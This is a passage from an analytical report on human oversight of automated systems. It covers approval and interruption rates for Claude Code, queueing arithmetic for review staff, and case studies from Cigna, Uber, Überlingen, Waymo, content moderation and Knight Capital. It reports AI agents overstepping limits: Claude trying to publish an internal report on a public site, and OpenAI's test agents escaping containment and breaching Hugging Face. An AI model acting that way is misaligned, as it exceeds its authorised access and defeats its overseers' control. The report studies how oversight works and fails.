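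Data from real use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it does not measure the rate of harm across all use.

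### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run single commands, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more.

The two rates cannot prove that on their own. If at least 97% of commands are harmless, approving 97% could be right. A user may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they noticed a danger. But the 39% shows that these users are willing to refuse when they have an opinion about what they are reading.

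A plan is easier to judge than a command. It comes before the work starts, when changing course is easy, and it describes the work in ordinary language. A request to approve a command interrupts the user midway through the work, and the command may be hard to decipher. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that, across agent products, users get the most information when they approve plans or file edits, and the least in the most common kind of request, which shows a raw command on a single line.

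This suggests asking people about fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to approve a plan, but a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A plan to upload the report would have looked fine to anyone, and approving it could not have prevented the attempt to publish. The classifier stopped that attempt and asked the user what to do.

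Deciding everything in advance may do even worse. In Yan's experiment, people also wrote policies about which consequences to allow, and those policies blocked less overreach than either human approval or automated review of each action. It is probably better to have a person approve the plan and then check departures from it separately. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one command or ruling out a whole approach, since otherwise an agent may look for another way to do what the user objected to.

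### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks something or the user interrupts.)

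Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The technology news site The Decoder stressed instead that these users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since interruptions nearly doubled but 91% of turns still had none.

Some of the rise in interruptions may not reflect extra attention. A user who approves each command can stop Claude by refusing, but one who has turned the prompts off can only interrupt, so the same objection counts as an interruption instead of a refusal. To find out whether people supervise more or less overall, researchers would have to add refusals and interruptions together and check how many came in time to prevent harm. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached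 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

For work that is easy to undo, the change seems sensible. If approving each command catches as little as the August test suggests, a developer who stops doing it loses little protection and has more time to examine the results. If Claude rewrites a file badly, she can interrupt it and restore the old version.

But when an agent's actions go ahead unless the person watching stops them, she has to react in time, and a command that deletes a remote database can finish before she has read it. In a sample of nearly a million actions taken through Anthropic's API, the service that lets other companies build on its models, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and it could not always distinguish a real action from a test. If the figure is roughly right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible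 actions would make about eight requests per 1,000 actions, few enough for a person to read.

On the API, people were also less involved in harder tasks. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and advises policymakers not to require it, which would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from that policy, but its test does suggest that under such a rule people could end up approving many requests and refusing few.

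### Cigna's batches of denials

Claude Code's users drifted into approving requests without reading them. The American health insurer Cigna designed a process in which its doctors approved denials in bulk without reading them, according to a 2023 investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The process, called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), compares each test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign.

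Former Cigna employees said that the company's medical directors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

A well-rested doctor would have done no better than a tired one, because a batch of mismatched codes contains nothing she could dispute. To find grounds for objecting, she would have had to open a patient's file, and directors' monthly scorecards showed how fast they cleared cases. Reviewing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim until bulk signing lowered the cost of denying it.

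Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% would, so the other 95% of denials would stand whether or not they were right. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld it because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding one would have required a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

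Cigna (2023) called the news coverage inaccurate. In its fuller reply, it said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received them, and automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked this way. It said that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code and that most patients would owe nothing extra. It also said that PxDx was simple code-matching without algorithms or AI, and that medical directors reviewed the claims that did not match.

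Those last two statements are hard to reconcile with the timing. Software can match codes without a doctor, but a doctor cannot judge in 1.2 seconds whether a patient needed a test. The 94% figure does not resolve this, because the dispute is about the other claims. Neither ProPublica's figures nor Cigna's show how many of those denials were wrong.

Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx complied because its doctors made the final decision. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) took the policyholders' allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, and let part of the case proceed. The judge found that the plans' wording did not mean an algorithm could decide "so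 long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the facts alleged, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Cigna won some points. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue these claims because they did not rebut the company's evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law.

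By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and both sides had nearly finished exchanging documents. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) notes a similar class action over PxDx in Connecticut and an existing trial date of 30 November 2027 in the California case.

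## Too few reviewers, or none on duty

Cigna's doctors were at work but spent about a second on each claim. Even a careful, well-informed reviewer may be busy with another case or asleep at home, as the bank's analysts were when the flat buyer's payment arrived at 2 a.m. Whether anyone answers in time depends on how many cases come in, how long each takes and how many people are working. An organisation can calculate much of this before it switches a system on.

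### Review as a queue

Cases waiting for a reviewer form a queue, like customers at a bank counter. Let

- λ be the arrival rate, the number of cases that come in per hour;
- μ be the service rate, the number one reviewer can finish per hour;
- *c* be the number of reviewers on duty;
- ρ = λ/(*c*μ) be the load, the share of the reviewers' time that the cases take up.

Cases can wait for review even when the load is below 100%, because they arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. For a single reviewer who needs five minutes per case on average, with random arrivals and service times, the average wait is 5ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes, where ρ is the load as a fraction.

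| Load | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes |
| 95% | 95 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes |

The wait rises so steeply because a reviewer cannot work on cases before they arrive, so she can catch up after a rush only in her spare time. At 50% load, she clears five extra minutes of cases in about ten minutes, but at 95% load the same backlog takes about 100 minutes, and another rush will probably come before she has finished. At 90% load, cases already wait 45 minutes on average, yet a manager who sees that the reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day may think she has room for more work.

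Now suppose a system escalates 18 cases an hour, each takes five minutes on average, and the response window is ten minutes. The standard model for several reviewers sharing one queue is called M/M/c, where each M stands for random ("memoryless") timing, first of arrivals and then of service. In this model, the chance that a case waits longer than a time *t* is

*P* = *C*e<sup>−(*c*μ − λ)*t*</sup>

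where *C* is the chance that all reviewers are busy when the case comes in. With *a* = λ/μ, which is 1.5 here, two reviewers give

*C* = [(*a*²/2)/(1 − ρ)] / [1 + *a* + (*a*²/2)/(1 − ρ)] = 4.5/7 = 64%

Two reviewers can finish 24 cases an hour, six more than arrive. Ten minutes is a sixth of an hour, so the exponent is −6 × 1/6, or −1, and *P* is 64% × 0.37, or 24%.

| Reviewers | Load | Cases that have to wait | Average wait | Cases that wait over 10 minutes |
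|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 24% | 47 seconds | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 6.4 minutes | 24% |
| 1 | 150% | Nearly all | Keeps growing | Nearly all, once the backlog builds up |

Cutting the team from three reviewers to two saves a third of the wages but makes about 20 times as many cases late. A reviewer working alone finishes 12 cases an hour, so the backlog grows by 6 an hour and reaches 48 by the end of an eight-hour night. The next reviewer would need four hours to clear it, not counting new cases.

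These waits end when a reviewer opens the case. If she must also decide within the ten minutes, 18% of cases are late with three reviewers and 43% with two. The chance of a timely response, *r*, in the earlier comparison of approval and veto would therefore be 82% with three reviewers and 57% with two. About 14% of cases would be late even with no queue, because some reviews take longer than ten minutes.

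Sharing a queue can shorten waits considerably. Suppose two departments each have two reviewers and receive 18 cases an hour, and 24% of cases in each wait over ten minutes. If they merge their queues, reviewers are still busy 75% of the time, but only 7% of cases wait that long, because one department's idle reviewer can take the other's cases. This works only if all four reviewers can judge both kinds of case.

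In the model, reviewers work at the same pace however long the queue is. In practice, the lone reviewer may avoid the backlog of 48 cases by spending three minutes and 20 seconds on each case instead of five minutes, which lets her keep up with 18 an hour. The manager then sees no backlog, although each case gets a third less time. Some field evidence suggests that less time makes review worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

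### Covering nights and breaks

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If each person is away six weeks a year for holidays, illness and training, it takes about 4.7. Three such posts need about 14 people.

The bank's analysts already cover 9:30 a.m. to midnight. Covering the other nine and a half hours would take 66.5 hours a week, or about 1.7 more people, not counting cover for leave. If the filter freezes only two or three payments a night, the wages per case will look absurdly high. The bank might reasonably decide to have an analyst on call at home, or to accept the occasional lost sale. But it should decide by comparing the wages with the harm from late answers, because the number of cases is a poor guide to what each one is worth.

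A post with few cases can also be understaffed. If a lone reviewer is busy 20% of the time, one case in five arrives while they are handling another, and if both are urgent, one has to wait. Breaks reduce cover further. Two people scheduled for a night shift provide only one reviewer at a time if they take turns to rest.

### Models of an overloaded queue

When cases come in faster than people can review them, an organisation has to decide which ones to leave unreviewed. Two designs from 2026 take opposite approaches to this choice. Both are models without supporting evidence from real reviewers.

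*SARC* denies unanswered requests by default and uses the M/M/c formula to estimate how long an escalated case will wait for an operator. In its worked example, an agent must wait for a purchasing manager's decision before placing an order of €50,000 or more, and the software denies the order if no decision comes within 600 seconds.

Ten minutes is also the window in the example above, so if 18 such orders came in every hour, two managers would let up to 43% of them lapse regardless of merit. (The true share would be somewhat lower, since a lapsed order leaves the queue and frees time for others.)

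*SARC* argues that whoever decides what to escalate must also consider the staffing. If lowering the limit to €25,000 doubled the orders from 18 to 36 an hour, three managers would have no spare time and the queue would tend to grow without limit. An agent might instead halve the orders from 18 to nine an hour by not proposing those it could expect to be questioned. With two managers on duty, only about 2% of orders would then wait more than ten minutes to be opened, which is nearly as good as hiring a third manager. For a team of 20, halving the number of cases would help far more than adding one person.

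*SARC* compares the average wait with the response window, but that test is too lenient. With two reviewers, the average wait is 6.4 minutes, well within the ten-minute window, yet nearly a quarter of cases wait more than ten minutes. A designer should instead limit the share of late cases.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) presents a model in which more of the system's decisions stand without review as the queue grows. The system gives each case a risk score and escalates it to a reviewer only if the expected cost of a mistake is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying other cases, which depends on the backlog. Suppose a mistake costs £1,000 and a review costs £4 in wages. When the queue is empty, one more case might add £1 of delay, so the system should escalate anything with at least a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If a long backlog raises the delay cost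 to £16, the cut-off rises to 2%, and a case with a 1% risk that would have been reviewed when the queue was empty no longer is.

This makes sense if delay is harmful and the system is usually right, as in the earlier arithmetic on unanswered cases. But it also makes the amount of human oversight depend on how busy the office is, which a customer or regulator would probably not guess from a policy that promises review of "high-risk" cases.

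The model allows for periods when the system becomes less reliable, for instance because fraudsters change their methods. The cut-off should then fall so that people review more cases, provided the added risk of mistakes outweighs the added congestion. Wang and Rachev also prove that if a safety rule requires review of every case above a certain risk, and those cases arrive faster on average than the reviewers can finish them, the organisation must either break the rule or let the queue grow without limit.

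An arrangement that stays below that limit can still be unsafe. Suppose two reviewers can together finish 24 cases an hour. The safety rule sends them 15 an hour in normal times and 60 when the system is unreliable, which is a tenth of the time. The average is 19.5, so the queue counts as stable in the model. But an unreliable spell of five hours would leave 180 cases waiting, which would take another 20 hours to clear. The model also leaves out reviewers' mistakes, so it overstates what escalation achieves, especially when reviewers are rushed.

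Hiring more reviewers solves the problem only if the work stops growing. Naito's model assumes that the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while hiring adds a fixed number of people, so the work eventually overtakes the staff. If the work grows by 30% a year, a one-off doubling of staff postpones that point by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left, so Naito favours limits on how much people can submit.

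That conclusion depends on growth continuing at the same rate for years. Naito points to the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. Trade press linked the increase to drafting with AI, but one month is not enough to establish a trend. The model also applies only where anyone can submit work, as at patent offices, courts and scientific journals, whereas a company that runs its own AI agents can run fewer of them.

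### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), examined what that change had done. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US.)

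Under the old arrangement, the driver watched the road and took over if necessary, while a colleague in the next seat followed the car's planned path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified note-taking and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators this was an operational decision that let it put more test cars on the road. The operator in the crash had started her training as a note-taker and switched to the combined job in October 2017.

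The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could not prevent one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

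The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. No review queue could work that fast, so the second operator mattered as another observer in the car. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had taken away a layer of protection and given the remaining operator more to do, since she now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A colleague in the next seat would also have reminded her of her duties and would almost certainly have noticed her phone.

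The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone, rather than single staffing. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely looked at the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked video of this operator before the crash.

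It is uncertain whether a second person would have prevented the death, because that person's main job would have been the laptop, and they might have been looking at it during those few seconds. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. Volvo's simulations suggested those systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

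When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also used a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, kept Volvo's automatic braking system on, cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph and changed the software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber made all these changes together, nobody can say how much the second operator contributed.

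### The Überlingen collision

Two controllers were rostered for the night shift at the Zurich air traffic control centre on 1 July 2002. One went to rest in a lounge about 20 minutes before a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) found that managers had known about and tolerated such rest periods for years. The resting controller normally returned in the morning, and the lounge was out of earshot, so his colleague would have had to phone him for help.

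The remaining controller had only three aircraft to handle, but he had to do it from two workstations with separate screens and radio frequencies. He used one for the two jets that later collided and the other for a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, which neither controller had known about when they agreed on the break. He tried to arrange the Airbus's landing by phone, but the main lines were off for maintenance and the backup line had a fault. In the last five minutes before the collision, he paid more attention to the Airbus than to the two jets, which were converging at the same height.

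The maintenance had also switched off the visual warning that normally appears on a controller's screen when aircraft are about to come too close. Nothing on the screen showed that it was off, and the controller did not know. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger on their own equipment but could not reach him.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min 8 s | A conflict warning appears in Karlsruhe |
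| 1 min 56 s | Karlsruhe starts phoning Zurich and fails to get through in 11 attempts |
| 55 s | Zurich's direct phone lines come back; later calls go unanswered |
| 43 s | The Zurich controller tells the Russian crew to descend |
| About 35 s | Collision-avoidance equipment on board tells the Russian crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 32 s | An audible warning sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |

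The Russian crew kept following the controller's instructions and descended, as did the Boeing. The controller thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had already called him twice. He missed the Boeing crew's radio message that they were descending, partly because the Airbus was transmitting on the other frequency at the same time.

One controller could easily have handled the average workload from three aircraft. In queueing terms, light traffic gave little protection because two tasks became urgent at once, and the failed phones made the simpler one take much longer than usual. BFU criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, for allowing one controller to cover the night alone. Flight International's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the job needed at least two people to be safe. Skyguide later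 assigned three controllers to the job.

A second controller could have watched the two jets while his colleague dealt with the Airbus, so this collision is stronger evidence for the value of staffing than the Uber crash. But staffing was again only one of several causes. The visual warning might have alerted even a lone controller in time, and the aircraft would probably have missed each other if the Russian crew had followed the instructions from their onboard equipment. BFU also blamed contradictory international rules on whether pilots should follow that equipment or the controller.

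The number of people in the room would have been a misleading measure of staffing. A manager, a system manager and another controller, who was there to help the technicians, were present during the maintenance, but the working controller did not know what their jobs were. The BFU recommended that at least two controllers always be on active duty, with one more for approaches such as the Airbus's and others to cover breaks. Without cover for breaks, a rule requiring two controllers could easily have produced the same arrangement as before.

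### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at its height. Driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

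Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the company's "fleet response" agents, who answer these requests remotely. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

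M/M/c would not have predicted this, because it assumes that cases arrive independently. That is roughly true on a normal day for cars that need help in different parts of a city, but a power cut gives many of them the same problem at once. The team of three reviewers in the earlier example is normally busy half the time and opens 99% of cases within ten minutes. If cases triple to 54 an hour for one hour, the team falls behind by 18 cases, and the last case in the queue waits about half an hour. Clearing the backlog takes another hour after cases return to their normal rate.

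A stationary car can also create more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to move particular cars before the rest could go. That is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately, and answering requests in the order they arrive could be a poor way to clear the street.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such cars are generally programmed to stop and request remote help when they cannot determine what to do. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". Each car may have done what its designers intended. Stopping when no one responds is usually a cautious rule for one car on an ordinary day, because other drivers can go around it. But when many cars stop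 at once during an emergency, they block the roads.

At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electricity company's site. Waymo apologised at a public hearing and said the surge had also slowed answers on its hotline for police and fire crews. These crews were best placed to report the most urgent cases.

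The 7,000 crossings show that most dark signals did not stop the cars for good, but not how long cars waited for an answer. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Any rule would have to cover bad days as well as average ones. Hiring enough agents for a citywide power cut would leave most of them idle the rest of the year, so a company would also need people it could call in quickly and a way to handle the most harmful delays first.

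### YouTube and Facebook in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube and Facebook sent most of their content moderators home because of Covid-19. Both companies already used software to find posts that broke their rules, and people reviewed many of the results. For several months the companies had far fewer reviewers but still had to handle the posts the software flagged.

YouTube said it could either remove only as much as its remaining staff could review, or let the software remove more videos without review and accept that some removals would be wrong. It chose the second option. YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second, the most it had ever reported in a quarter. The share of appealed removals that it reversed also rose, from about 25% (41,000 videos) in the first quarter to about 50% (roughly 160,000) in the second.

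Facebook took action on about 1.7 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter but only 911,000 in the second. On Instagram, which it owns, action against child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from about 1 million posts to 479,000. Facebook said it relied heavily on people to review these kinds of posts, and that their decisions also helped its software find copies. Over the same period, action against hate speech on Facebook rose from 9.6 million posts to 22.5 million, which the company attributed largely to better automatic detection in more languages.

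Whether the platforms removed too much or too little when reviewers were absent also depended on whether software could act without them. YouTube let its software act without human review, and wrongful removals rose. Where Facebook needed people to review posts before it could act, harmful posts were more likely to stay up.

The totals are an imperfect measure of mistakes because they also depend on what people posted, which the pandemic may have changed. YouTube's appeal figures are better evidence that accuracy fell, but creators appealed only about 3% of removals, probably the ones they thought most unfair. Mistakes may have been much less common among the other 97%.

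Instagram's removals of suicide and self-injury posts fell from 1.3 million in the first quarter to about 275,000 in the second, then recovered to around 1.3 million in the third as Facebook brought reviewers back. This recovery supports the staffing explanation. YouTube also began returning work to its human moderators that September, after its software had removed too many videos that broke no rules.

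## Unclear responsibility for stepping in

An office with enough reviewers to keep its queue short can still leave a warning unanswered. Suppose the bank's fraud filter develops a fault and emails all five analysts on duty. Each may assume a colleague is dealing with it. An analyst who opens the email may find that only the head of fraud can switch the filter off. The head of fraud may hesitate because switching it off will bring complaints within minutes, while nobody may ever connect her with the losses from leaving it on.

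### Why five recipients can be worse than one

When several people could act, each tends to feel less obliged to, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If an analyst working alone would act on 80% of alerts, five analysts deciding independently would do better only if each acted on more than about 28%. If each acted on 20%, the group would leave about a third of alerts unanswered, compared with a fifth for the analyst working alone.

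Game theorists have a model, the volunteer's dilemma, in which this happens without anyone being lazy. Suppose that acting costs an analyst *k* in time and trouble, and that each analyst loses *L* if nobody acts. An analyst who is the only recipient acts whenever *k* is less than *L*. With *n* recipients who cannot see what the others are doing, each would prefer that someone else did it. The model settles where acting and waiting are equally attractive, which means that *k* = *Lq*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, where *q* is the chance that any one analyst does nothing. The chance that nobody acts is then

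*q*<sup>*n*</sup> = (*k*/*L*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>

| Recipients | Nobody acts, if acting costs a tenth of *L* | Nobody acts, if acting costs half of *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 6% | 42% |
| 20 | 9% | 48% |

*L* is the analyst's own loss, which may be tiny even when the bank stands to lose millions. If *L* is smaller than *k*, even a sole recipient does nothing. Real people are often more conscientious than this. A shared screen showing who has taken the alert also removes much of the guessing.

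Evidence that people feel less responsible in larger groups comes mostly from work other than overseeing automated systems. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment in which 140 people in 32 teams brainstormed through shared software. Diffusion of responsibility helped explain why people in larger teams held back more. But a brainstorming team can manage with less from each member, while at least one person has to act on an alert.

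### Adding a second person

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simple flight simulator. An automated aid alerted them to events that needed a response, but missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone.

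*Automation*, Skitka's fuller report to NASA, shows that across all participants, people missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). If two partners each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. A study of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large.

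However, the second student had little chance to help. This "co-pilot" was supposed to watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, and only the "pilot" could press the response buttons. Pairs of real pilots in a parallel NASA study also made these errors, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

An earlier experiment in the same NASA report links errors more directly to responsibility. Students worked alone, and those who said that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. They said this after the session, though, so some may have said it to explain their mistakes.

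#### Checking after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone. The others were told that a robot had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks. The robot made no mistakes in the first 240 pictures but missed five defects in the last 80. Students checking after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2.

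The two groups spent about the same time on each picture, uncovered about as much of it and felt equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot were looking without fully taking in what they saw. If so, asking reviewers whether they feel responsible or timing how long they look would not reveal the problem.

The evidence is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts just results in the predicted direction. It could also be because people overlook rare targets, even when they have no partner to rely on. Students working alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 pictures, while those with the robot went through 240 pictures without finding one it had missed.

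The second check was still worth having. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects, and the students who checked after it raised the total to about 94, or 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone. If the second checkers had been as alert as the students working alone, they would have missed roughly 0.8 defects instead of 1.7, so their loss of attention roughly doubled the number of missed defects.

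#### When a second checker helps

If one checker misses a share *m*₁ of errors and a second misses a share *m*₂ of those that remain, the share that gets past both is *m*₁*m*₂. Two people who each miss 20%, independently, let through only 4%. If each relies on the other and misses 45% instead, they let through about 20%, the same share as one careful person working alone, with twice the staff.

How much people reduce their effort seems to depend on what they know about their partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes earlier research in which people checking after a very reliable partner put in less effort when they had other tasks. Studies with a moderately reliable partner found no such effect, and people may even work harder to make up for a poor one. Reduced effort is less worrying when the partner is very reliable, because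 there are few errors left to find. The danger is greatest when the first checker seems reliable but has a weakness that the second does not know about.

A second checker therefore helps most when she judges the case before seeing the first checker's answer, or can see something the first checker cannot, as a second controller might have done at Überlingen. She also needs to be able to act on what she finds, unlike the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment. Giving her formal responsibility may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

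Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight also depends on professionals talking to one another, and that confident AI output may discourage them from asking a colleague. Her essay does not measure this directly, but it points to a kind of second check that a staffing chart would not show. When an analyst is unsure about a payment and asks a colleague, she chooses when a second opinion is worth having, and the colleague knows she is waiting for an answer.

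### Knight Capital's 97 emails

On 1 August 2012 a software fault caused the American broker Knight Capital to make millions of unwanted share trades and lose more than $460 million. Knight's software had been emailing staff about the fault since 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before trading opened. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

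A technician had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. The eighth still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

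When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The eventual loss works out to about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Senior staff saw almost at once that unexplained shares were piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail as well.

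The emails probably went unread because nobody thought that this kind of message needed an answer. Diffusion of responsibility is a less likely explanation. Although the emails went to a group, the SEC did not report that anyone read them and left them to a colleague. Sending them to one person might have changed nothing unless Knight had also told that person what they meant and what to do.

After 9:30, people were watching and knew that something was wrong, but the SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting was a serious step because the system handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. Anyone who disconnected it over a harmless glitch would have held up many customers and had to explain why. A loss limit that cut the connection automatically would have spared technicians that decision.

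The SEC also found that Knight could have prevented the losses by including the emails in its monitoring. That is plausible, because staff had 89 minutes to act, but someone would have had to realise why an error about a function abandoned nine years earlier mattered that morning.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had investigated two alerts about the agents before the break-in. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report that August.

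| Date | What people did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | Another alert follows the failure of an internal service. Responders find that it has been compromised, take it offline and begin repairs. |
| 7 July | The hacking evaluations resume. |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face. |
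| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to investigate again. |
| 20 July | They connect their agents with the Hugging Face break-in and begin containing them. |

Unlike Knight's staff, OpenAI's staff responded to their warnings. In June they correctly identified where the activity came from, which may have reassured them, because a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking. In July they acted more firmly but treated the incident mainly as a fault in the compromised service. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests within two days.

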